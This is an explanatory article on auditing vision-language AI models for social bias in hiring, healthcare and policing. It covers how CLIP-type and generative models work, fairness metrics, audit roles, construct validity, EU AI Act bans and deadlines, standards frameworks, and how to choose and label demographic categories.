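# Auditing vision-language AI for social bias: what an adequate audit requires, and what hiring, healthcare and police audits leave out

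## What vision-language systems are and what a bias audit measures

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that processes images and text together. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) lists captioning, answering questions about pictures and finding images that match a description among the standard tasks for these models. A VLM can also score how well each of several captions fits a photograph. Organisations use or have proposed such systems for judging job applicants, reading medical scans and searching for suspects. A bias audit is a documented test of whether a system treats or portrays social groups differently, with stated criteria for failure.

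Much of the best evidence about bias in real use comes from systems narrower than VLMs, such as face-matching systems, which compare one face with others and take no text. Those findings suggest what to test in a VLM, but they do not show how a VLM will behave.

### How the models work

CLIP is the best-known contrastive model, a type of VLM that scores how well an image and a text match. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it at OpenAI on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). One encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, and another turns a text into a list of the same length. In each training step, the model predicted which of the N × N possible pairings in a batch of N pairs were real. Training made the two lists point in more similar directions for real pairs and less similar directions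 for mismatched ones. The training data had no separate labels for race or sex. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) point out in *Data Matters Most* that any social signal has to enter through the captions.

To classify a photograph with CLIP, a user writes candidate texts, such as "a photo of a doctor" and "a photo of a nurse". Suppose their similarity scores with the photograph are 0.27 and 0.25. CLIP multiplies the scores by a scaling factor and converts them into probabilities that add up to one. With a factor of 100, the maximum that Radford and colleagues set, the 0.02 difference becomes 88% for "doctor" and 12% for "nurse". CLIP can't answer "neither" unless the user adds it to the list.

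An audit therefore also has to test the list of labels. Radford and colleagues ran 10,000 face photographs through CLIP with a list that combined race and gender labels with three crime-related labels, such as "thief", and four non-human ones, such as "gorilla". CLIP gave a crime-related or non-human label to 35.0% of the photographs of children aged three to nine. When the researchers added "child" to the list, the same model gave those labels to 4.3% of the same photographs.

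CLIP can also work in reverse, finding the images that best fit a text. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used it to retrieve the 100 closest face photographs for each of 374 words. For "terrorist", CLIP returned mostly Middle Eastern men. The photographs showed little besides faces, so nothing in them could justify the match.

A generative VLM answers in free text. It usually begins by cutting the picture into small patches and turning each patch into a list of numbers. *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the 2023 paper that introduced the open model LLaVA, describes a simple way to connect these lists to a language model by multiplying them by a trained matrix, so that they take the same form as the language model's representations of words. The language model then processes the picture and question as one sequence and writes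 its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If it is shown a woman in hospital scrubs and asked for her job, its reply may begin "She is a". The model then has a probability for every token in its vocabulary, including "nurse" and "doctor", and the reply depends on which one it picks. Unlike CLIP with a two-item list, it can also write that the picture does not show her job.

The two designs overlap. LLaVA's image encoder comes from CLIP, and *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) notes that many models mix contrastive and generative training. A chatbot built on a contrastive model may therefore contain that model's skew, but an auditor has to measure how much the skew affects the chatbot's answers. *A Unified Framework and Dataset for Assessing Societal Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that both the size and the direction of bias changed with the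 kind of input and output, such as image-to-text versus text-to-image. An audit that finds no bias in captions is therefore poor evidence about bias in image search.

### Where a social trait can enter

Faces are an obvious source of social information in a picture, but hair, clothing and objects carry it too. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies image taggers, which attach descriptive words to pictures. It cites work in which taggers labelled female snowboarders as men, apparently because the taggers associated snowboards with men. A tagger may likewise link long hair with nursing. Religious dress can also show which group a person belongs to as clearly as a face can.

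Backgrounds also matter. Al Sahili and colleagues tested CLIP on cropped faces and on photographs of people in scenes such as offices and laboratories. The larger version of CLIP had almost three times the smaller one's racial skew in crime-related labels on the cropped faces, but less than half its skew on the scenes. The two image sets also differ in the people they show and in their racial categories, so the reversal cannot be attributed to backgrounds alone. But an auditor who used only one set would have chosen the more skewed model for the other.

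Video adds voice and accent. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of research on harms from algorithms, cites speech recognisers that got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. An interview tool that fed such transcripts to a VLM would pass on the errors, though the recognisers themselves were not VLMs. A name on a CV can also expose a person to racial bias. The same review cites a study of online advertising in which searches for first names common among Black people returned more adverts containing the word "arrest".

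Radford and colleagues collected CLIP's training data with search terms drawn mainly from English Wikipedia, which is reason enough to suspect that the quality of an answer also depends on whether the prompt is in English or in a language such as Urdu or Yoruba.

### Three things called bias

"Bias" can refer to at least three different problems. The first is unequal error rates, where the system makes more mistakes for some groups than for others. The second is unequal allocation of opportunities, which can produce allocative harm, the harm of withholding an opportunity, resource or correct decision. The third is stereotyped portrayal, a form of representational harm, which covers demeaning, stereotyping or erasing a group. Katzman and colleagues stress that representational harm concerns the standing of a whole group, so it can affect people who had no contact with the system.

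An invented case shows how much these measures can differ. A company uses a VLM to screen video applications from 100 men and 100 women. An expert panel judges 60 of the men and 30 of the women to be qualified. In each group, the system wrongly rejects 10% of the qualified applicants and wrongly passes 10% of the unqualified ones.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants who pass | 54 of 60 | 27 of 30 |
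| Unqualified applicants who pass | 4 of 40 | 7 of 70 |
| Total who pass | 58 of 100 | 34 of 100 |

The system has the same error rates for men and women, but it fails on selection because it passes 58% of the men and 34% of the women. If its written summaries also called the men "decisive" and the women "pleasant" for similar answers, it would fail on portrayal too.

The company could defend the gap in selection by pointing out that the system follows the panel's judgements equally well for both sexes. A critic could reply that the panel's idea of "qualified" may itself favour the careers men have had, and that the women lose the interviews either way. If the company passed 46 men and 46 women, choosing qualified applicants first, it would reject 14 qualified men and no qualified women. When the share of qualified applicants differs between groups, no system that does better than chance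 can equalise both error rates and selection rates, so somebody has to decide which matters more for the task at hand.

When Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on photographs of members of the US Congress, it classified their gender with 100% accuracy. But it applied the labels "executive" and "doctor" more often to the men, and words about hair more often to the women.

Biased portrayal of a group can lead to biased allocation of opportunities. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) gives the example of a system that mistakes female computer scientists for teachers and so keeps them out of university recruitment. It is less clear whether a measured stereotype predicts a lost job. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that associations inside CLIP-type models carried through to the images they retrieved, though its method could not fully establish cause.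 *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (2024) looked at text-only language models and found that common bias measures did not reliably reflect gaps in decisions. The difference may arise because retrieval follows almost directly from the model's similarity scores, whereas a hiring decision involves further steps. An auditor who wants to know whether a system affects who gets interviews should measure interview decisions directly.

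A system can also treat groups equally and be unfit for all of them. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested eight generative VLMs with questions about hiring, law and healthcare, using 1,505 face photographs. Many questions, such as whether the person was a nurse or a doctor, could not be answered from the picture, so the correct answer was "Cannot tell". Meta's Llama-3.2-Vision gave an unsupported label 99.0% of the time. Its gap between demographic groups was only 0.7 percentage points, the smallest of the eight, because a rate that close to 100% leaves little room for one. Ovis2.5 gave unsupported labels 5.4% of the time but had a gap of 7.1 points, so a ranking by gap alone would put Llama ahead of it.

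### Benchmarks, audits, assessments and reviews

*FairLens* is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of images, questions and scoring rules that anyone can run on a new model. *Audit Cards* (2025) treats a benchmark as one kind of evaluation that can take place within an audit. An audit is a larger process that an organisation carries out systematically. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes it as comparing a system's behaviour with clearly stated expectations.

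Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) write in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that an effective external audit must also reach a result, such as pass or fail, so that others can act on it. The UK government's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* defines a bias audit more loosely, as a check of inputs and outputs for unfair bias, and mentions no pass mark. The stricter version is more useful to a buyer or regulator, because without a threshold the provider (the organisation that develops the system) can call any disparity the audit finds acceptable.

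An impact assessment is more open-ended. ISO (2025), the international standards body, describes it as a study of how a system and its foreseeable uses may affect individuals, groups or society. In an ethical review, people with the power to refuse a use or a study judge whether it is acceptable and on what conditions. Ethical review is easy to confuse with "ethics-based auditing", which *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) presents as a way to check a system against ethical principles and prompt discussion among its developers, but discussion alone cannot stop a use or a study.

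| Activity | Question | Who can act on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | How does this model score on a fixed set of tasks? | Developers improving a model, and buyers comparing several |
| Bias audit | Does this system meet stated criteria for how it treats and portrays groups? | The provider, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) and, where the law gives it a role, a regulator |
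| Impact assessment | Whom might this system affect, and how? | Usually the organisation that plans to build or use it |
| Ethical review | Should this use or study go ahead, and on what conditions? | A board or official with power to refuse |

A tool meant to detect honesty from faces shows why the last row needs separate reviewers. The tool might be wrong equally often for every group, and so pass a bias audit that tests only for differences between groups. A review board could still reject it on the grounds that a face is not evidence of honesty.

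### Who carries out the audit

Internal auditors work for the organisation under audit. They can see code and data early enough to fix problems, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that outsiders do not regard their findings as independent. A commissioned auditor is an outside firm that the organisation hires. An independent auditor, in the strict sense, has no contract with the organisation.

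The usual terms "first party", "second party" and "third party" blur the last distinction. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes a hired consultancy as a second party and keeps "third party" for organisations with no contractual tie to the developer. Raji and colleagues note that others call the same consultancy a third party. Lam and colleagues, who work for an audit firm, would count a paid auditor as independent if strict safeguards against conflicts of interest are in place. That position has a precedent in financial auditing, where the audited company normally pays, but it makes the auditor's independence depend on the safeguards.

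*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed work on audits of how AI systems fit together and found that more than half of the documents did not specify who the auditor was. Most of the audits had no external, independent auditor.

### The steps of an audit

1. Define the system, its use and the people it affects, and put the plan before an ethical review that can refuse it.
2. Choose the social categories and decide how to label the people in the test.
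3. Choose the languages and cultural settings.
4. Obtain test images lawfully and with consent.
5. Write prompts and tasks that resemble the real use.
6. Choose the metrics and the thresholds for failure before seeing any results.
7. Run the tests and state the uncertainty, including for intersectional groups (people who share a combination of traits, such as Black women over 60).
8. Report the results and decide whether to use, change or withdraw the system.
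9. Correct the faults and audit again.

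## Deciding what to audit and whether the use is acceptable

An auditor first has to decide whether to audit the base model, the product a provider builds on it, or one deployer's use of that product with the deployer's own prompt, pass mark and human reviewers.

### The base model, the product or the use

Suppose a software company builds a video-interview scorer on a general-purpose VLM. The product takes still frames and a transcript from each recorded interview and prompts the model to rate the applicant's communication from 0 to 100. A retail chain buys it, adds a line to the prompt saying it wants "energetic" staff, and sets a pass mark of 80. Its recruiters watch only the interviews that pass.

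An audit of the base model would ask it standard questions about a fixed set of photographs. It might find that the model describes women in headscarves as less confident than other women, which would be useful to every company that builds on the model. But it would miss mistakes in the transcripts and the effect of the frames the product picks. The base model also has no pass mark, so the audit could not show how many people lose an interview.

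An audit of the product would run whole recordings through the scorer at its default settings. This would catch transcript errors for applicants with particular accents, but it would miss the "energetic" line, which could lower the scores of older or disabled applicants, and the chain's pass mark. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves with averages of 70 and 67 and a standard deviation of 10. The table shows each group's pass rate and the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group.

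| Pass mark | First group | Second group | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (the provider's default) | 84% | 76% | 0.90 |
| 80 (the chain's choice) | 16% | 10% | 0.61 |

Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact. The same product passes this test at one setting and fails it at the other.

An audit of the chain's use would measure which applicants get through the whole process, including the recruiters' decisions. Recruiters can't correct a wrongful rejection if they never watch the interview, and they may turn down more women than men among the applicants who pass the automated screening. But this audit could not show whether a gap came from the model, the transcript or the prompt. Its results would not apply to another customer, and they would leave out anyone who saw the camera requirement and did not apply.

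An audit of whether applicants get a fair chance has to examine how the chain uses the product, with tests of the product and the model to trace the cause of any gap. A provider with no customers yet can only audit the product, and should state which prompts and pass marks its results cover.

Auditing at several levels requires access that a deployer often lacks. The EU's AI Act addresses part of this problem by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with its suppliers on information and technical access, as the law firm DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. The requirement exempts some open-source components, but not general-purpose models.

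Under the Act, a user can also become a provider. An employer that prompts a general chatbot to rank applicants has given it a new, high-risk purpose, and so takes on the provider's duties. According to DLA Piper, the original provider must then hand over documentation and known limitations and give targeted access for testing. The 2024 text of the Act exempted original providers that had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, so a buyer should read the model's terms of use before planning an audit that depends on the original provider's help.

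### Whether an image can answer the question

Before measuring bias, auditors have to ask whether an image can show what the system is supposed to predict. This is a question of construct validity, or whether a measurement captures what it is meant to measure. A photograph can show that a worker is wearing a hard hat, but that doesn't mean it can show whether the worker is careful.

Whoever writes a VLM's prompt decides what it is asked to measure and how. "Rate this applicant's conscientiousness from 1 to 10" will usually produce a number, whether or not that number measures conscientiousness. A fluent answer is not evidence of validity, as Llama-3.2-Vision's unsupported labels in *FairLens* showed.

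Emotion is the most familiar target. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues reviewed the research on facial movements and found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl when they are not angry, for example when concentrating. A system can therefore detect scowls accurately and still detect anger poorly. It may do even worse for someone with facial paralysis.

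The evidence on criminality is weaker. In *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images* (2016), Wu and Zhang reported almost 90% accuracy in separating photographs of convicted and unconvicted Chinese men. Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov replied in *Physiognomy's New Clothes* (2017) that the unconvicted men in the published examples wore white collars and seemed to smile slightly, while the convicted men frowned. The classifier may therefore have relied on clothing and expression. Even a perfect classifier would only predict conviction, which depends on the police and courts as well as on whether someone committed a crime.

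Defenders of such tools have their strongest case in personality prediction. Kachur, Osin and colleagues trained neural networks on photographs from 12,447 volunteers who had also filled in a personality questionnaire (*Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images*, 2020). The average correlation between predicted and self-reported scores was 0.24. The system would correctly pick the more conscientious or more outgoing of two random people about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The volunteers supplied their own pictures, so some of the signal may come from how people choose to photograph themselves.

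Equal error rates do not make a construct valid, because they are calculated from labels that may be wrong. Suppose human raters watch videos of two groups of 100 calm applicants and wrongly label 20 people in each group "hostile". A model that copies the raters exactly makes no errors in either group when measured against their labels, and it passes 80% of each. A bias audit would find nothing wrong, yet 40 calm people would lose an interview for hostility they did not show. If the raters had instead mislabelled 10 people in one group and 30 in the other, the error rates would still be zero. The selection rates would differ, at 90% and 70%, but they would not show that the labels were false.

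Defenders correctly point out that human interviewers judge faces too, and less consistently, which is a good reason to audit interviewers too. But an applicant misjudged by one interviewer can try another employer, whereas a widely sold tool could repeat the same mistake at every employer that uses it.

They also argue that a score need not capture an inner trait so long as it predicts performance at work. This argument is stronger, but it changes the claim the provider has to prove. The provider must now show that the scores predict performance in the job in question, and must measure performance by something other than a manager's impression of the same face. An auditor can test what the images contribute by scoring the same interviews from the transcript alone. If those scores predict performance just as well, the employer gains nothing from the images and can drop them, along with the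 social information they carry.

The plan submitted for ethical review should therefore state in one sentence what the system infers, from what, and for which decision, and then give the provider's evidence for that inference. If the provider has none, the reviewers should refuse the use before anyone spends money on a bias test or asks people for their photographs.

### Uses that the EU bans

EU law already bans some of these uses. Most of the bans in Article 5 of the AI Act have applied since 2 February 2025. A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, added bans, effective 2 December 2026, on generating child sexual abuse material and intimate images of people without their consent. The table follows the amended text as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

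| Banned use | Exceptions |
|---|---|
| Inferring emotions in workplaces and educational institutions | Medical or safety reasons |
| Categorising individuals by biometric data to infer their race, religion, philosophical beliefs, politics, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets; categorising biometric data in law enforcement |
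| Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Supporting a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime |
| Building face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | None |
| Real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places | Where strictly necessary to find missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; or to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years |
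| Scoring people's social behaviour or personality over time, where this leads to disproportionate treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting | None |
| Manipulating people, or exploiting their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm | None |
| Generating realistic intimate images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Providers of systems not intended for this, if they have adequate safeguards; for child abuse material, a "without right" defence under national law |

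The Act also does not apply at all to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, or to systems developed and used only for scientific research.

If the retail chain's scorer infers enthusiasm from faces or voices, it probably breaks the AI Act's ban on emotion inference in the workplace, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines count recruitment as part of the workplace. Inferring enthusiasm from the transcript alone would probably be lawful under Article 5, since the Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data. Article 5's list of banned practices does not include scoring conscientiousness from faces. The Act would regulate such a score as a high-risk hiring tool but would not forbid it, however thin the evidence for it, so the reviewers would have to forbid it themselves.

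The police ban also covers only some searches of video footage. The Act defines remote biometric identification as comparing a person's biometric data with a reference database. A VLM that searches live footage for "a man in a red jacket" makes no such comparison, so it may fall outside the ban. Searching recorded footage for a known face is biometric identification, but the ban covers only real-time use.

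When police rely on an exception, the Act comes closest to requiring an ethical review that can refuse the use. National law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority must authorise each use. In an emergency, police can start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. If authorisation is refused, they must stop at once and delete the results.

### High-risk systems and their new dates

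High-risk systems, the class below the banned ones, are legal if their providers and deployers meet certain duties. Stand-alone high-risk systems include many used in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. The other high-risk systems are products, or safety components of products, that EU product law already covers, including some medical devices.

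The duties for stand-alone systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's Digital Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. Its recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's summary, a stand-alone system that reaches the market before the December 2027 date falls under the duties only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Because of the delay, a private employer could use an unmodified 2027 interview scorer for years without these duties applying, though discrimination and data protection law would still cover it.

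### What the general frameworks leave open

Several general frameworks describe how an organisation should deal with bias. An early one, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), sets out an internal audit procedure with five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. The procedure places an ethical review of the intended use in the scoping stage, before any testing, and allows the company to stop a project. But auditors judge the system against the company's own principles, so the audit will be vague if those principles are.

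The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", an organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. Under "manage", it decides whether development or deployment should go ahead. NIST deliberately left each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable.

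iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* describes ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) as a set of requirements for establishing and improving an AI management system, meaning an organisation's policies and procedures for handling AI. A certificate is therefore evidence that a company has procedures, but not that any particular scorer treats women and men alike. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on impact assessments but sets no requirements that a company could fail to meet.

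IEEE 7003, a standard from the engineering body IEEE, deals directly with bias. Its main tool is a "bias profile", a running record of whom the system affects, which groups the data represent and what the developers decided about bias. An outside auditor can check this record.

The AI Act's duties will be binding. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. It also requires the data to be "sufficiently representative" (quoted in Davenport, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*). The Act's new Article 4a allows the use of sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to examine and address bias. Providers must document how they measured potentially discriminatory impacts, but the Act doesn't specify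 which metrics to use.

Some deployers will also have to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use a stand-alone high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. It does not cover an ordinary private employer like the retail chain.

| Framework | What it requires or recommends on bias | What it leaves open |
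|---|---|---|
| Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) | Review the use, then test for harms to affected groups | Categories, languages, metrics, sample sizes and pass marks |
| NIST framework | Evaluate and document bias, then decide whether to proceed | The same five, including how much risk is acceptable |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Run a process for assessing effects on people | The same five |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Identify affected groups and foreseeable harms | The same five |
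| IEEE 7003 | Keep a bias profile and justify the choice of groups and data | Metrics, languages, sample sizes and pass marks |
| AI Act, provider's duties | Examine data for bias, use representative data and document discriminatory impacts | Metrics, sample sizes and pass marks; categories follow loosely from discrimination law, and languages from the place of use |
| AI Act, rights assessment | Name the affected groups, the risks to them and the planned response | Any test of the system, and so all five |

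A company could follow the voluntary frameworks by testing only in English and comparing only men and women, as long as it wrote down its reasons. Some fields have more specific rules. For example, New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring tools prescribes a calculation but sets no pass mark.

On 16 November 2026, the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for the rights assessment, open for comment until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Deployers will have to send their results to a market surveillance authority, but Article 27 does not require them to wait for the authority's approval.

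A separate method for EU-funded researchers is stricter about how to combine risks. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it rates likelihood and severity on a four-level scale for each right, without numerical scores or averaging across rights. Not averaging is a sensible rule for any ethical review, because an average could let a scoring system's strong privacy protection offset its discrimination against disabled applicants.

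### The unfinished European standard on bias

A European standard could eventually fill some of these gaps. Authorities presume that a provider that follows a "harmonised" standard, one the EU has formally listed in support of the Act, meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, lists an English version dated November 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

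The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the full set of harmonised standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, counts only one published so far, on quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that an earlier draft of this standard failed to win enough national votes and drew 1,288 comments.

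To save time, the standards bodies have agreed that a draft can skip its final vote if the public consultation goes well. Comments from the consultation would then wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the bias standard takes this route, providers could be relying on a first edition with unresolved objections. Outsiders also have trouble following the work because draft standards are confidential. In late November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

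DIN describes the draft standard as covering bias that is "unwanted" by the provider and deployer according to their own specification of the system. The retail chain specified that it wanted energetic staff. If the scorer marks down older applicants as a result, the chain could argue that the system is working as specified and the standard does not apply, although a court could still find age discrimination.

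In the meantime an auditor can use ISO/IEC TS 12791, an international document on treating unwanted bias. *Standardised bias?* points out that it is a technical specification and not a full standard. The document's contents list (ISO/IEC, 2024) places acceptance criteria in the "inception" stage, before design begins, which is the right time to set them. But its title limits it to classification and regression, tasks in which a system outputs a category or a number. It therefore fits the chain's 0-to-100 score but not the written comments that a generative VLM might add about each applicant, so the auditor would have to write the criteria for those.

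## Choosing social categories and labelling people

Testing for bias requires named groups to compare. An auditor can draw these groups from the law where the system operates, the harms already documented in that setting, and the people the system will assess. Support from any one of these sources should be enough to include a group, because each source has gaps.

Suppose the retail chain uses its video-interview scorer in the UK. The Equality Act 2010 lists disability as a protected characteristic but doesn't mention accent. The auditor still has reason to include accent, because speech recognisers make more mistakes for some speakers than for others. Disabled applicants could explain whom the disability category needs to include, such as people who stammer or can't look steadily at a camera. An auditor working from the statute alone might test for disability bias using only a few photographs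 of wheelchair users.

### What the law protects and what audits test

The table compares the main protections against workplace discrimination with what VLM audits usually cover. India's constitutional bans on discrimination apply mainly to the state, so private employers there face fewer rules.

| Trait | US (federal) | EU | UK | India | Usual VLM audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as two groups |
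| Race or ethnicity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a few groups |
| Religion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Age | From 40 | Yes | Yes | Not named | Sometimes |
| Disability | Yes | Yes | Yes | By statute | Rarely |
| Pregnancy | Yes | As sex discrimination | Yes | Through maternity law | Rarely |
| Gender identity | Through court rulings on "sex" | Gender reassignment, through court rulings on "sex" | Gender reassignment | By statute, for transgender people | Rarely |
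| Caste | Not named | Not named | Not named, but may count as ethnic origin | Yes | Rarely |
| Body size | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Sometimes |
| Class | Not named | "Social origin", in the Charter of Fundamental Rights only | Not named | Affirmative action only | Rarely |
| Nationality or migration status | National origin, and citizenship status for some workers | Nationality, for EU citizens | Nationality, as part of race | Place of birth | Rarely |

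Local law can add to these lists. Seattle bans caste discrimination, for example, and New York City bans discrimination by height and weight.

Research on AI bias has concentrated on gender. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems of all kinds. Of these, 79.9% studied gender, 30.2% race or ethnicity, 20.6% age, 19.1% religion and 13.2% nationality. Among the 151 papers on gender, 138 considered only men and women. Some researchers said they studied gender because large datasets with gender labels already existed.

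An audit that covers only a few racial groups can also miss the worst result. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) measured the probability that each of five VLMs would answer "yes" when asked whether people in photographs had various traits. For Middle Eastern people, every model's "yes" probability was above average for at least 88% of the negative traits. An audit that compared only Black and white people would not have found this.

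### Attempts at broader coverage

*MultiModal Bias* (2023) was an early attempt to widen the list, using images from Flickr to test VLMs for bias beyond gender and race. The following year Hamidieh and colleagues organised the 374 words in their CLIP study into So-B-IT (Social Bias Implications Taxonomy), which has ten types of bias, including health, education, crime, religion, politics and appearance. They took words from earlier lists and added about 40% of the words GPT-3.5 suggested. They acknowledge that the result leans towards Western concerns.

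So-B-IT covers many kinds of stereotype, but the only groups it compares are two genders and seven races, as labelled by crowdworkers. Its search terms include "disabled" and "mentally ill", so it can show which races CLIP associates with the word "disabled", but it can't show how CLIP treats disabled people.

The study still gives a strong reason to test several categories together. Of the four CLIP-type models that Hamidieh and colleagues compared, DebiasCLIP, a version adjusted to reduce gender bias, had the least gender bias and the most racial bias. A developer who measured only gender would have judged it the least biased of the four. Its image encoder also differed from the original CLIP's, so the adjustment may not be the only cause of these results.

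Later benchmarks compare more kinds of people. *VIGNETTE* (Raj, Wei and colleagues, 2025) covers 167 identities across eight dimensions, including ability, age, religion, physical traits and socioeconomic status. The researchers placed synthetic images of two people side by side and asked three VLMs questions such as who was having difficulty with a task. The models tended to pick disabled people, older people, people with obesity and members of non-Christian religions. Because the models had to choose one of the two people, the results show the direction of their associations but not how often they would make such a judgement unprompted.

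Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026), in *Melange*, tested 23 open models on age, gender, appearance, socioeconomic status, race, religion and disability. The models could answer "unknown", which was always the correct answer. When a picture replaced the written description of the people, the share of "unknown" answers fell by an average of 29 percentage points. The models could identify the traits in the pictures 90–95% of the time, so failure to recognise them does not explain the fall. When the models picked someone, they made the stereotypical choice about three-quarters of the time.

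A category on the list can still be too coarse. *Melange* sorts ages into child, teenager, adult and elderly, so a 35-year-old and a 55-year-old would usually both be "adult". US law protects workers from age discrimination starting at 40, but a comparison of these groups could miss an employer that rejects everyone over that age.

Class raises a different problem because the images have to make it visible. One *Melange* scenario compares a person "on welfare" with one who is "well off", so an image generator has to draw someone who looks poor. The test then covers only people who resemble the generator's images of poverty, and most people who receive welfare may not.

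### Whose label it is

A label such as "Black" or "over 60" is a measurement, and it can be wrong or measure something other than what the auditor intended. Self-reported labels come from the person shown, perceived labels from an observer, and model-inferred labels from software. *FACET* (2023), an image benchmark covering 50,000 people, uses perceived labels for gender presentation, skin tone and age group.

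*Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023) explains that the choice between self-reported and perceived labels depends on the question. Self-reports show how members of a group fare, while perceived labels show how a system treats people who look a certain way. For example, if most people take a 62-year-old woman for 45, her interview score belongs with the over-60s when the auditor is testing whether older applicants lose out on jobs, but with the younger-looking applicants when the auditor is testing whether the scorer penalises wrinkles. Both questions can matter in court, because UK law generally also protects people who suffer discrimination over a trait they are wrongly thought to have.

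Model-inferred labels are cheap to produce, but on their own they only show how one model sorts people. They can also fail most often for the groups an audit is meant to protect. Schumann and colleagues point out that if a face detector misses more people with darker skin, the people it misses get no label and drop out of the results. *Melange* used Qwen models to screen and tag its images before people checked them, and then tested other Qwen models. This is more defensible for synthetic images, because there is no real person to ask. For photographs of real people, an auditor should check inferred labels against self-reports or several human raters, separately for each group, before using them.

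Even random labelling errors can hide a disparity. Suppose a system wrongly rejects 20% of one group and 10% of another, and the groups are the same size. If 20% of the people in each group are mislabelled as members of the other, the measured rates become 18% and 12%. The measured gap is then 6 points instead of 10, and an audit that allows a gap of up to 8 points would pass the system.

Errors in real labels are often systematic. Cu, Dundas and colleagues (2025), in *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales*, asked 90 hospital patients to rate their own skin tone and had three annotators rate photographs of their foreheads and cheeks. Each annotator was consistent from one viewing to the next, but the three often disagreed with one another. They also tended to choose ratings nearer the middle of the scale than the patients did, rating people who called themselves light as darker and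 people who called themselves dark as lighter. The patients had no mirror or photograph, so their own ratings aren't a perfect standard either.

### Race, ancestry and skin tone

Race is a social category whose boundaries vary between countries. Ancestry refers to where a person's ancestors came from. FHIBE, a dataset of photographs of people who gave consent, includes their self-reported ancestry and pronouns. Skin tone is a physical property, but how it looks in a photograph also depends on the lighting.

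Some researchers prefer to label people by skin tone rather than race because, as *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) notes, racial categories depend on social context and studies define them inconsistently. Skin tone is the better choice when the suspected cause of bias is optical, such as a camera that underexposes dark faces, but it is a poor substitute for race when the cause may be a name, a hairstyle or a stereotype. For example, a model that gave lower scores to applicants with braids could harm light-skinned and dark-skinned Black women equally, and a comparison by skin tone might not reveal the bias.

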